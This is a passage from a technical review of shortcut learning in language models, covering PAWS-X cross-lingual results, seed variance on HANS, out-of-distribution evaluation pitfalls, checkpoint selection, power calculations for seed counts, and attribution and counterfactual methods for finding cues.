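| Translate-test | 88.7 | 89.3 | 88.4 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 82.3 |
| Translate-train | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Merged | 90.8 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 87.2 |

The merged scores, which range from 83.1% to 90.8%, are the usual historical baseline. In English, the model scored 93.5% after training on English alone and 93.8% after merged training.

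A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" provides a baseline for these scores. It scores 54.6%, because about 1,092 of the 2,000 test pairs are non-paraphrases. The zero-shot score for Korean, 71.7%, is 17.1 points above this baseline, which is 38% of the distance to a perfect score. In English, the model covers 86% of that distance. Yang and colleagues' bag-of-words model averaged between 52.7% and 55.2%, about the same as the baseline. A model that followed word overlap and answered "paraphrase" every time would score 45.4%.

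### Transfer between languages or reliance on overlap?

All four regimes train on PAWS pairs, in which the number of shared words barely predicts the label, so a model that relied on it would do badly even in training. A high PAWS-X score after such training mainly shows that the model can apply in one language what it learned in another. It doesn't show whether the same model would rely on word overlap if trained on ordinary paraphrase data. Training data made a large difference in the BERT results above, where the score on the same test pairs was 33.5% without PAWS training data and 85.0% with it.

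A test for the shortcut has to use a model trained only on ordinary pairs, such as those in QQP. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) does this in English, training on QQP and testing on PAWS. For another language, the QQP-trained model should be tested on English PAWS first. If it fails there, a language difference isn't needed to explain a low score on PAWS-X. If it does well in English but badly in Korean, the problem is more likely to be cross-lingual transfer.

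Accuracy by label helps distinguish the two problems. A model that relies on word overlap gets the paraphrases right and the other pairs wrong. Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, trained multilingual BERT on English PAWS and found the opposite pattern in Korean. The model correctly classified only 55.7% of paraphrases but 86.6% of non-paraphrases, compared with 94.9% and 92.4% in English. Its low Korean score therefore isn't evidence that it relies on word overlap.

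The same model did worse still when the two sentences of a pair were in different languages, such as French and German, and its average accuracy fell from 81.4% to 69.2%. It correctly labelled 45.7% of the paraphrases and 88.3% of the non-paraphrases. Sentences in different languages have few words in common, and Rajaee and Monz suspect that the model treats low overlap as a sign of different meaning despite its PAWS training. They suggest that this bias could come from pretraining or from shared sequences of two or three words in the PAWS training data, but they tested neither explanation.

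In a control experiment, researchers shuffled the words within every training sentence and tested the model on normal sentences. Its average accuracy on PAWS-X dropped to 55.4%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer. On XNLI, a translated test set for NLI, it dropped only from 65.7% to 63.8%. This favours PAWS-X, since a model can't solve it from word counts alone. But shuffling also destroys any cues in short word sequences, so the experiment does not rule out shortcuts based on them.

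There is some evidence that such a cue exists. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) measured how well BLEU-4, a score based on shared sequences of up to four words, separates paraphrases from non-paraphrases in the PAWS-X test sets. A randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase 70.5% of the time in English, 62.6% in German and 53.4% in Korean, where 50% is chance. Swapping words probably breaks up more shared sequences than back-translation does. A model trained on English PAWS could learn to use this difference in scores and then lose accuracy in Korean, where the difference nearly disappears. The loss would look like poor transfer, although another shortcut would have caused it. The Korean figure also depends on how the software splits Korean text into units, so the comparison between languages is rough.

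### Translation errors and wrong labels

Yang and colleagues showed the translators one sentence at a time so that the other wouldn't influence the translation. As a result, the two sentences in a pair sometimes use different names for the same thing. In one German pair, "Slovak" remains "Slovak" in the first sentence and becomes "Slowake" in the second. In a Chinese pair about the merger of two scouting councils, one sentence keeps names such as "Four Rivers" in English and the other translates them. A model has to work out that the English and Chinese names refer to the same council, which the English test does not require.

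Translating the two sentences of a pair separately can shift a model's answers in one direction. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied this on XNLI, where translators also worked on premises and hypotheses separately. XLM-R, trained on English, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, although the true share is 33.3% in every language. They attribute the difference to lower word overlap in the translated pairs. When they adjusted the model to make its predictions match the true shares, its average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%.

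They also found that training on translated text helps even if the test set doesn't include that language. Training data machine-translated into Finnish raised the XNLI average to 83.4%. Translate-train beats zero-shot transfer on PAWS-X by 5.6 points, and some of that advantage may come from training on translated text rather than on the test language. Lower overlap might also explain some of the missed paraphrases in Korean. Both explanations are guesses, because Artetxe and colleagues did not run their experiments on PAWS-X.

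Some labels are wrong in every language because they were wrong in English. Yang and colleagues found that their best model matched the official label in all seven languages for 61.7% of the 2,000 test pairs, and in none of them for 32 pairs. Most of the 32 are hard or ambiguous, and some have incorrect labels. In one mislabelled pair, Sarah marries "Lea Thomas Wright Hill" in the first sentence and Thomas Wright Hill marries Sarah Lea in the second, yet the official label is "paraphrase".

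These 32 pairs are only 1.6% of the test set, but they account for roughly a quarter of the 124 or so errors that a model with 93.8% accuracy in English makes. A small improvement in English may mean only that a model agrees more often with doubtful labels.

### Word order and case marking

The role of word order varies across languages. In English, "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" differ only in word order. German marks the object on the article, so "Den Schauspieler bezahlte der Arzt" still means that the doctor paid the actor, although the actor comes first. A German speaker testing for the overlap heuristic would include such sentences, but translating from English is unlikely to produce many.

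In Korean and Japanese, small particles after a noun show its role. In one English PAWS-X pair, Derek must defeat Slovak in one sentence and become Slovak in the other. In the Korean version, the name appears once as "Slovak-eul" and once as "Slovak-i". Software that splits text at spaces counts these as different words, so a pair with very high word overlap in English can have noticeably less in Korean, and the words themselves show part of the difference in meaning.

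Zero-shot accuracy averages 84.5% for the three European languages and 72.7% for the three Asian ones. Yang and colleagues give two reasons: their machine translation system worked better for European languages, and the Asian languages differ more from English in structure. The first reason cannot explain this gap, because zero-shot transfer involves no machine translation. Chinese, which has no case endings or particles, scores higher than Japanese and Korean, which mark case with particles, but three languages with different scripts are too few to show that case marking is the cause.

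### HANS-style sets in other languages

A test written directly in the target language avoids translation problems. The Chinese version of HANS in *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* has 1,941 pairs, 1,428 targeting lexical overlap and 513 targeting subsequences. The researchers first looked for both patterns in OCNLI, an NLI corpus that annotators wrote in Chinese, and found that 79.5% of the matching pairs were entailments. They then wrote 40 templates based on the sentence structures they found. Chinese speakers scored 98% on a sample.

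This set is less balanced than the English HANS. The published accuracies imply that only about 28% of its pairs are entailments, so always answering "non-entailment" would score about 72%. XLM-R, trained on several English NLI datasets, scored below that baseline, at 69.6% overall.

The effect of adding Chinese training data depended heavily on its source. Adding OCNLI improved XLM-R's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs, as described earlier, but adding a machine translation of MNLI, which is about eight times as large, lowered it from 57.8% to 41.9%. Evidently, more training data in the test language can strengthen the heuristic.

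Translators can also adapt a test to its new setting. For *KurdSTS*, Abas, Veisi and Ali (2025) machine-translated PAWS into Central Kurdish and had reviewers correct the result. In their version, flights from New York to Florida become flights from Erbil to Sulaymaniyah. The sentences are more natural for Kurdish readers, but the pairs no longer match the English ones exactly, so comparisons between the two languages are less precise.

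### Recent scores

The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent for models trained on English PAWS. InfoXLM is a multilingual model whose pretraining included translated sentence pairs. PIXEL-base processes text as images instead of splitting it into word pieces. The PIXEL-base and BERT-base scores come from *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), the XLM-R and InfoXLM scores from Rajaee and Monz, and the multilingual BERT scores from Yang and colleagues.

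| Model | English | French | Spanish | German | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 93.5 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| XLM-R | 94.4 | 89.5 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 81.9 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| InfoXLM | 94.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| BERT-base | 93.6 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.3 | 52.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| PIXEL-base | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 64.7 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

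A model's accuracy in English is a poor guide to its accuracy in the other languages. BERT-base matches multilingual BERT in English but scores below the 54.6% baseline in Chinese. PIXEL-base is the weakest model in English but beats BERT-base in all six other languages.

BERT-base's results also show that a model may do well on PAWS-X after learning little of the language. It seems to have learned very little French, since it scored 38.7% on the French part of XNLI, where guessing gives 33.3%. It still scored 79.0% on French PAWS-X. A model can perhaps reach that score by comparing the positions of names, numbers and repeated words, without having learned what most of the words mean.

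Other recent papers report PAWS-X results that can't be compared directly with these figures. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) fine-tunes on the PAWS-X training data, so its results, averaged over ten seeds, do not measure reliance on overlap. *BidirLM* (2026) reports F1, which combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are correct with the share of true paraphrases found. Always answering "paraphrase" would give an F1 of about 62% for that label and an accuracy of 45.4%.

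*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) tests generative models without any fine-tuning. The prompt contains both sentences in the original language and instructions in English, with A standing for "paraphrase" and B for "not a paraphrase". This comes closer to testing for the shortcut because the models are not fine-tuned on PAWS pairs. But PAWS and PAWS-X have been public since 2019, so a large model's pretraining data may include the pairs and their labels.

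## Reading a score and comparing two training runs

A model's score on HANS or PAWS depends on more than its reliance on word overlap. The score may be low because of an unlucky seed, the random number that sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. It may be high because the model trained longer, saw the test pairs in pretraining, or answers "non-entailment" to nearly everything. A difference in score between two training methods can have the same causes, so a tester has to rule them out before crediting the method.

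### One hundred runs of the same training

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three epochs (passes through the training data) each time. Only the initial weights of the added output layer and the order of the training examples differed between runs. Accuracy on the MNLI development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 runs were right on the same 6,526 of the set's 9,815 sentence pairs and wrong on the same 526. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs.

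On the entailment half of HANS, every run scored at least 93% for each heuristic. The table shows percentage accuracy on the non-entailment half, with the five subcases of lexical overlap listed separately.

| Non-entailment pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap: subject-object swap | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
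| Lexical overlap: prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Lexical overlap: relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Lexical overlap: conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Lexical overlap: passive | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Two runs of the same standard fine-tuning can differ by 50 points on lexical overlap, so a researcher who compared single runs could mistake this variation for the effect of a new method. BERT's scores in the original HANS paper, 16% on lexical overlap and 0% on subject-object swaps, came from this same wide distribution. Some failures are much more stable across runs. No run scored above 4% on passives, so a single run is enough to show that BERT with this training fails on them.

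The runs may not cluster around one typical value either. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues that BERTs that do relatively well on lexical overlap and those that fail lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of weight settings with low loss, separated from other such regions by higher loss. A mean of 28% could then be an average of two kinds of model, so every run is worth plotting.

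HANS has 30,000 pairs, which sounds like plenty for a precise score. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why it isn't. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a run answers example *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over many seeds, the variance of the accuracy on *N* examples is

Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different examples. If the answers varied independently, the second term would be zero and the first would shrink as the test set grew. But HANS sentences from one template are so alike that a small change in the model flips many answers together. Over ten seeds, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS. The first term alone would give only 0.10 on HANS, so the covariance makes up more than 99% of the variance there.

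The usual error bar on an accuracy covers only the choice of test examples, so it leaves out variation between training runs. For 5,000 pairs and an accuracy of 28%, it is √(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000), or about 0.6 points, while the standard deviation between seeds in the lexical overlap row is 12 points. The problem also occurs beyond BERT and templates. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe for a language model with only the seed changed, and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the usual sampling error.

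Two runs can score differently on a test set even if neither model is better overall. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning BERT-base 1,000 times on MRPC, a paraphrase corpus. The test-set error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test examples. The 15% of seeds that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For BERT-large, the corresponding standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs did differ in quality.

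All these experiments start every run from the same pretrained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that the spread would be wider if the pretraining were repeated too, and a recent experiment on artificial data supports this. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between cities within the same part of the world, and tested it on angles that combined cities from two parts. The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. Median accuracy was 89% on angles of the trained kind, but accuracy on the new kind ranged from 7% to 50%. They repeated the fine-tuning with 14 seeds for seven of the models, and the fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less than the pretraining seed, except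 in models of middling quality. If the same holds for real language models, a method that works on one BERT checkpoint may not work on another, even if it was tested with many fine-tuning seeds.

### OOD sets that share the shortcut

An OOD set can contain the same cues as the training data, as the hypothesis-only baselines on MNLI's mismatched set showed. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how often this misleads people in extractive question answering, where a model answers by selecting words from a given text. They used two methods to rank ten models fine-tuned on SQuAD, the most common training set for the task.

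One ranking was by accuracy on an OOD set, and the other was by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing the words closest to those in the question, or the first name in the text when the question begins with "who". For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those that can be answered with it and those that can't, and measured the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

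They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. In the table, a high τ means accuracy on the dataset is a good guide to which models avoid the shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Average drop after training on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.28 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.09 |
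| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.17 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.21 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.22 |

Two of the five OOD sets were worse than in-distribution accuracy for choosing a model that avoids shortcuts. For example, T5-large scored best on NaturalQuestions but lost an average of 4.65% of its accuracy where a shortcut failed. ELECTRA-large, which tied for first place on SQuAD, the in-distribution set, lost 3.61%.

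The last column shows that these datasets do share shortcuts. Training on SearchQA or TriviaQA made RoBERTa-large about five times as dependent on SQuAD's shortcuts as training on SQuAD did, so the shortcuts must work well on those two datasets. But TriviaQA is also the best guide in the table, so shared shortcuts can't fully explain the pattern. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text format of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more, since a model can lose points on those datasets for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

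With only ten models, τ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the order of the top four datasets means little. The gap between those four and NaturalQuestions is harder to explain by chance. Questions that a shortcut can't answer may also be harder in other ways, so the reliance measure has the same weakness as the "hard" SNLI examples described earlier.

### When OOD accuracy follows in-distribution accuracy

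*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that OOD accuracy closely tracked in-distribution accuracy on several image tasks, including wildlife photographs and satellite pictures. This held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. If shortcuts were common and harmful, one might expect models with higher in-distribution accuracy to sometimes do worse on OOD data. The relation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

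Some simple arithmetic shows how this can happen even if models use shortcuts. Suppose further training raises a model's accuracy by 2 points on examples where a cue is right and lowers it by 10 points on the exceptions. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the cue is right in the test set:

- In-distribution, with the cue right 95% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = +1.4 points.
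- On an OOD set where it is right 90% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 10 = +0.8 points.
- On a set like HANS, where it is right half the time, accuracy changes by 0.50 × 2 − 0.50 × 10 = −4 points.

In this example, the two accuracies rise together on any OOD set where the cue is right more than 83% of the time, even though the model relies on the cue more than before. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives general conditions under which a change of test distribution exposes reliance on such a cue, and shows that the two accuracies are no longer positively related when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD sets it audits still show the positive relation, which suggests they are poor tests for shortcuts.

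There is also direct evidence of the hidden losses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that models with higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes had lower OOD accuracy, on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked within OOD sets where the two accuracies are positively correlated overall. One of these sets tests whether models can classify online comments as toxic or not. Using 710 language models, the researchers searched it for comments on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy, and found about 25,000 out of 52,823.

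A search through enough comments can find such a subset by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. They also found that randomly chosen subsets kept the positive relation. Mislabelled comments could produce the same pattern, since a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often, but they are unlikely to account for half the set.

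HANS and MNLI scores rise together across pretrained models of different quality. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base scored 84.5% on MNLI and 62.5% on HANS, while RoBERTa-large scored 89.1% and 77.1%. Across seeds of the same model, however, MNLI accuracy hardly changes while HANS accuracy varies widely. A method that raises both scores might therefore just be producing a generally better model, and one that raises only the HANS score might have had lucky seeds.

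A gain on one OOD set also doesn't reliably carry over to another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with up to 32 billion parameters on small samples of MNLI or SNLI and tested them repeatedly during training on seven OOD sets. They predicted each OOD accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy at the same point in training, then correlated the residuals between sets. For any two sets, the correlation could be positive for one model and negative for another. OPT-30B, trained on 128 SNLI examples, averaged 96.1% on SNLI, 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS. Guessing gives 50% on each. The correlations compare points within training rather than training methods, but they are a good reason to use more than one challenge set.

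### Training length and the choice of checkpoint

People often fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs because in-distribution accuracy stops improving by then. Tu and colleagues trained for 20 and found that accuracy on MNLI levelled off at around the third epoch, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Their BERT-base model scored 62.5% on HANS, up from 53.8% in earlier work, and they attribute the improvement to the longer training. Accuracy on PAWS followed the same pattern after training on QQP.

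The cause seems to be the rare training pairs that contradict the shortcut. The loss on non-entailment pairs with high word overlap took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss did. BERT's accuracy on pairs of the same kind in the development set also kept rising until about the tenth epoch, so it was not only memorising the training pairs.

In an appendix to *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) mention the same effect. They fine-tuned BERT for three epochs to match earlier studies, but note that training for more than ten epochs at the same learning rate significantly improved HANS scores in all their settings. They give no figures. Any method that adds a second round of training, or learns more slowly and so runs for longer, could gain several points on HANS without reducing the model's reliance on shortcuts.

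Training length also affects which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, gets tested. Researchers usually choose the one with the highest in-distribution accuracy. When that accuracy is flat from the third epoch to the twentieth, tiny fluctuations determine whether they end up with an early checkpoint or a late one, and the two can have very different HANS scores.

Choosing checkpoints by HANS accuracy avoids this problem but can make comparisons with earlier work unfair. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose among BERT's checkpoints and tested on the remaining 20%. Mean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 61.6% when they chose by MNLI accuracy. On a test of numerical reasoning, the same change in selection method raised accuracy from 41.1% to 48.2%. Researchers who tune their own method on HANS but take their baseline from earlier work therefore start with an advantage of nearly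 three points. The variation between seeds barely changed, so repeated runs are still necessary.

Some researchers instead choose models by their accuracy on rare groups within the validation data, such as non-entailment pairs with full overlap. This keeps the OOD set out of the decision, but the rare groups need enough examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests corrections for image classifiers, and one of its rare groups had only two validation examples. A large search over settings can produce a model that gets both right by luck, and accuracy in that study was much higher on the validation groups than on the test groups.

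Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) argue that a method for improving OOD accuracy is incomplete without a selection rule. They compared nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, and carefully done standard training matched the best results in the field. This suggests that some of the gains in earlier papers came from differences in tuning and selection.

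### A preference for one label

Answering "entailment" less often can raise a model's total HANS score as well as its score on the non-entailment half. Min, Yang and Wein saw this when they added Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), graphs of who does what to whom in a sentence, to the prompts for GPT-4o. Accuracy on HANS rose from 82% to 87%, which is about 1,500 more correct pairs, and the model gave 1,759 more "non-entailment" answers. On MNLI, the AMRs led to 2,274 more such answers among roughly 10,000 pairs, and accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the AMRs exaggerate small differences between sentences and do not help the model understand them.

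Two of their fine-tuned BERT models had similar total scores on HANS even though they answered most pairs differently. The model trained on text alone scored 52% and answered "entailment" to about 95% of the pairs. The model trained on text with AMRs scored 47% and answered "non-entailment" to about 87%.

A tester can check for this kind of shift by subtracting a constant from the baseline's "entailment" score until its accuracy on the entailment half matches the new model's. If the baseline then does as well as the new model on the non-entailment half, the new method has only moved the threshold between the labels. This adjustment uses the HANS labels, so the adjusted accuracy is a diagnostic and should not be reported as the baseline's accuracy.

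### Test pairs in the pretraining data

Pretraining data may include the test pairs from HANS as well as those from PAWS. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods for detecting such leaks in OPT and OLMo2, but most results were inconclusive. They saw no sign that the models had memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's training data is public, but its size made it too difficult to search.

Leakage is most damaging to claims about a single score. When two methods start from the same pretrained model, both have had the same exposure to the test, so the difference between their scores may still be informative. But a method that keeps the weights closer to their pretrained values might also preserve more of what the model memorised about the test, which would look like robustness. The safest remedy is to write new templates with the same structure as the HANS pairs. Putting new nouns and verbs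 into the old templates is easier, but a model that has learned those templates would still have an advantage.

### How many seeds to run

Suppose accuracy on the non-entailment half has a standard deviation of σ = 4 points between seeds, the same as for the constituent pairs in the first table, and a tester wants to detect a true gain of δ = 5 points. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of runs per method is approximately

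*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 25 ≈ 10.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both means. The formula treats σ as known, but the tester has to estimate it from the same runs and use a *t*-test, which raises the requirement to 12 runs per method, or 24 in total. The table shows what smaller and larger experiments can detect.

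| Runs per method | Smallest observed difference that is significant (points) | Chance of detecting a true five-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1 | about 20% |
| 5 | 5.8 | about 40% |
| 12 | 3.4 | about 83% |
| 15 | 3.0 | about 91% |

A comparison using three seeds, a common choice, would miss a real five-point gain about four times in five. Only an observed difference above nine points counts as significant, so the comparison would also overestimate any five-point gain it did detect.

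The number of runs needed grows with the square of the standard deviation. For lexical overlap, where the standard deviation was 12 points, detecting a five-point gain takes about 92 runs per method. That takes a lot of compute but is possible for BERT. Most people can't do that many runs with a large model, so they can only make claims about much bigger gains. A published standard deviation may also be unreliable. Tu and colleagues give 3.4 points in one table and 0.2 in another for what appears to be the same HANS result. Nine runs per method are needed if the larger figure is right, but two would probably be enough if the smaller one is.

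### A procedure for comparing two methods

1. Fix the rule for choosing checkpoints and settings before looking at the OOD set, and apply it to both methods. "The last checkpoint after ten epochs" is a good rule because it leaves nothing to chance. Both methods should also get the same number of trial settings.

2. Match the training length and the in-distribution accuracy. Both methods should make the same number of updates to the weights. If one ends up with a different MNLI accuracy, compare it with baseline checkpoints that have the same accuracy, or subtract the HANS score that its MNLI accuracy would predict, as Boglioni and colleagues did.

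3. Estimate the standard deviation from a few baseline runs, calculate how many seeds the comparison needs, and report every run. If the runs fall into two clusters, the share of runs in each cluster is more informative than the mean. Repeating the comparison on a second pretrained model guards against the kind of variation that Yang and Park found.

4. Report all six cells of HANS, and decide in advance which one the claim rests on, because one of six may well show a gain by chance. Add at least one challenge set of a different kind.

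5. Include a placebo, a version of the method that keeps everything except the ingredient that is supposed to work. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), a second round of fine-tuning on examples that a simpler model had failed to retain raised BERT's mean HANS accuracy to 70.5%. A second round on 63,390 random examples, the same number, made almost no difference, so the extra training alone can't explain the gain. Yang and Park gave their models the true coordinates of the cities, and OOD accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. With the coordinates shuffled among the cities, it stayed at 17%. For a method that penalises attribution on suspected shortcut words, the placebo is the same penalty on randomly chosen words.

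## Finding out which cues a model uses

HANS and PAWS test for shortcuts that people already suspected. Someone with a new dataset usually has to find the cues first. A sensible order is to search the data for surface patterns that predict the labels, compute attributions to see which words the model responds to, and then edit a suspected cue out of some examples to see whether the predictions change. The edits matter most because the first two steps can only suggest which cues the model uses.

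### Patterns that predict the labels

Counting words can find cues like "nobody" and "sleeping", but it misses cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. *UNMASK*, a pipeline from August 2026, covers both kinds of cue by having a language model write each suspected pattern as a short piece of code. For MNLI, GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposed up to five patterns per batch. Each pattern came with a line of Python that is true or false for any sentence pair. The test for negation, for example, checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 listed words, including "never" and "don't". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched the description. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172 of the original 625.

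The researchers ran each line of code on the 5,000 pairs and calculated an odds ratio for each label. Contradictions made up 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis and about 28% of the rest, as inferred from the published figures. The odds of a contradiction are therefore 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 with negation and 0.28/0.72 ≈ 0.39 without, so the odds ratio is about 2.9.

Checking 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 of them would appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level. The researchers corrected for this and also required each association to hold on the 30% of pairs they had set aside. They then chose the ten remaining associations with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

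On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the ten most predictive single words were all insults. The patterns from *UNMASK* also included mentions of six of the eight identity groups the dataset tracks, such as Muslims and black people. The search can only find patterns that code can check, so it misses cues like topic or style.

### Attribution

There are several ways to calculate a word's attribution score, *Aᵢ*. Let *f* be the model's output for a label, such as its probability, and suppose for simplicity that a single number *xᵢ* represents each word. Gradient times input multiplies that number by the slope of the output:

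*Aᵢ* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*xᵢ*.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), needs a baseline *b*, an input that stands for the absence of information. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

*Aᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

These scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), the total change in the output, a property called completeness.

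A model with two input words might have the output σ(2*x*₁ + *x*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The input is *x* = (1, 1) when both words are present, and the baseline is (0, 0). The output rises from σ(0) = 0.5 at the baseline to σ(3) ≈ 0.953 with both words present, a change of 0.453.

Gradient times input uses the slope of σ at 3, which is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. The first word scores 2 × 0.045 = 0.090 and the second 0.045. Together they account for less than a third of the change, because the output is saturated, meaning it is already so close to 1 that small changes to the words hardly affect it.

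For integrated gradients, the output at the point (α, α) is σ(3α). The first word's score is the integral of 2σ′(3α) over α from 0 to 1, which is ⅔ × (σ(3) − σ(0)) ≈ 0.302. The second word gets the remaining third, 0.151. The two scores sum to 0.453, which matches σ(3) − σ(0), as the method requires.

Both methods rank the first word above the second here, but saturation can also hide a cue completely from gradient times input. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example *f* = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, while integrated gradients gives 1.

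In a real language model, a vector of several hundred numbers represents each word, and both methods add up the scores of the individual numbers. A simpler alternative is the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm), which measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not which label the word favours. LIME doesn't use gradients. It hides many random subsets of the words, then fits a linear model that predicts the language model's output from the words that remain.

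### Removing the cue and keeping the label

In a counterfactual edit, the tester changes the suspected cue but keeps the correct label. If the prediction changes, the model was probably using the cue. *UNMASK* first used a check that takes less work. The check looks at pairs where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, such as entailments with a negated hypothesis, and tests whether the model predicts the usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten MNLI patterns, but pairs with and without a pattern may also differ in other ways.

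GPT-4o therefore rewrote pairs to remove the patterns. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B had to choose the original label without being shown it. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant at the 1% level. The table gives the change in probability in percentage points, apparently for BERT.

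| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in probability | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
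| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
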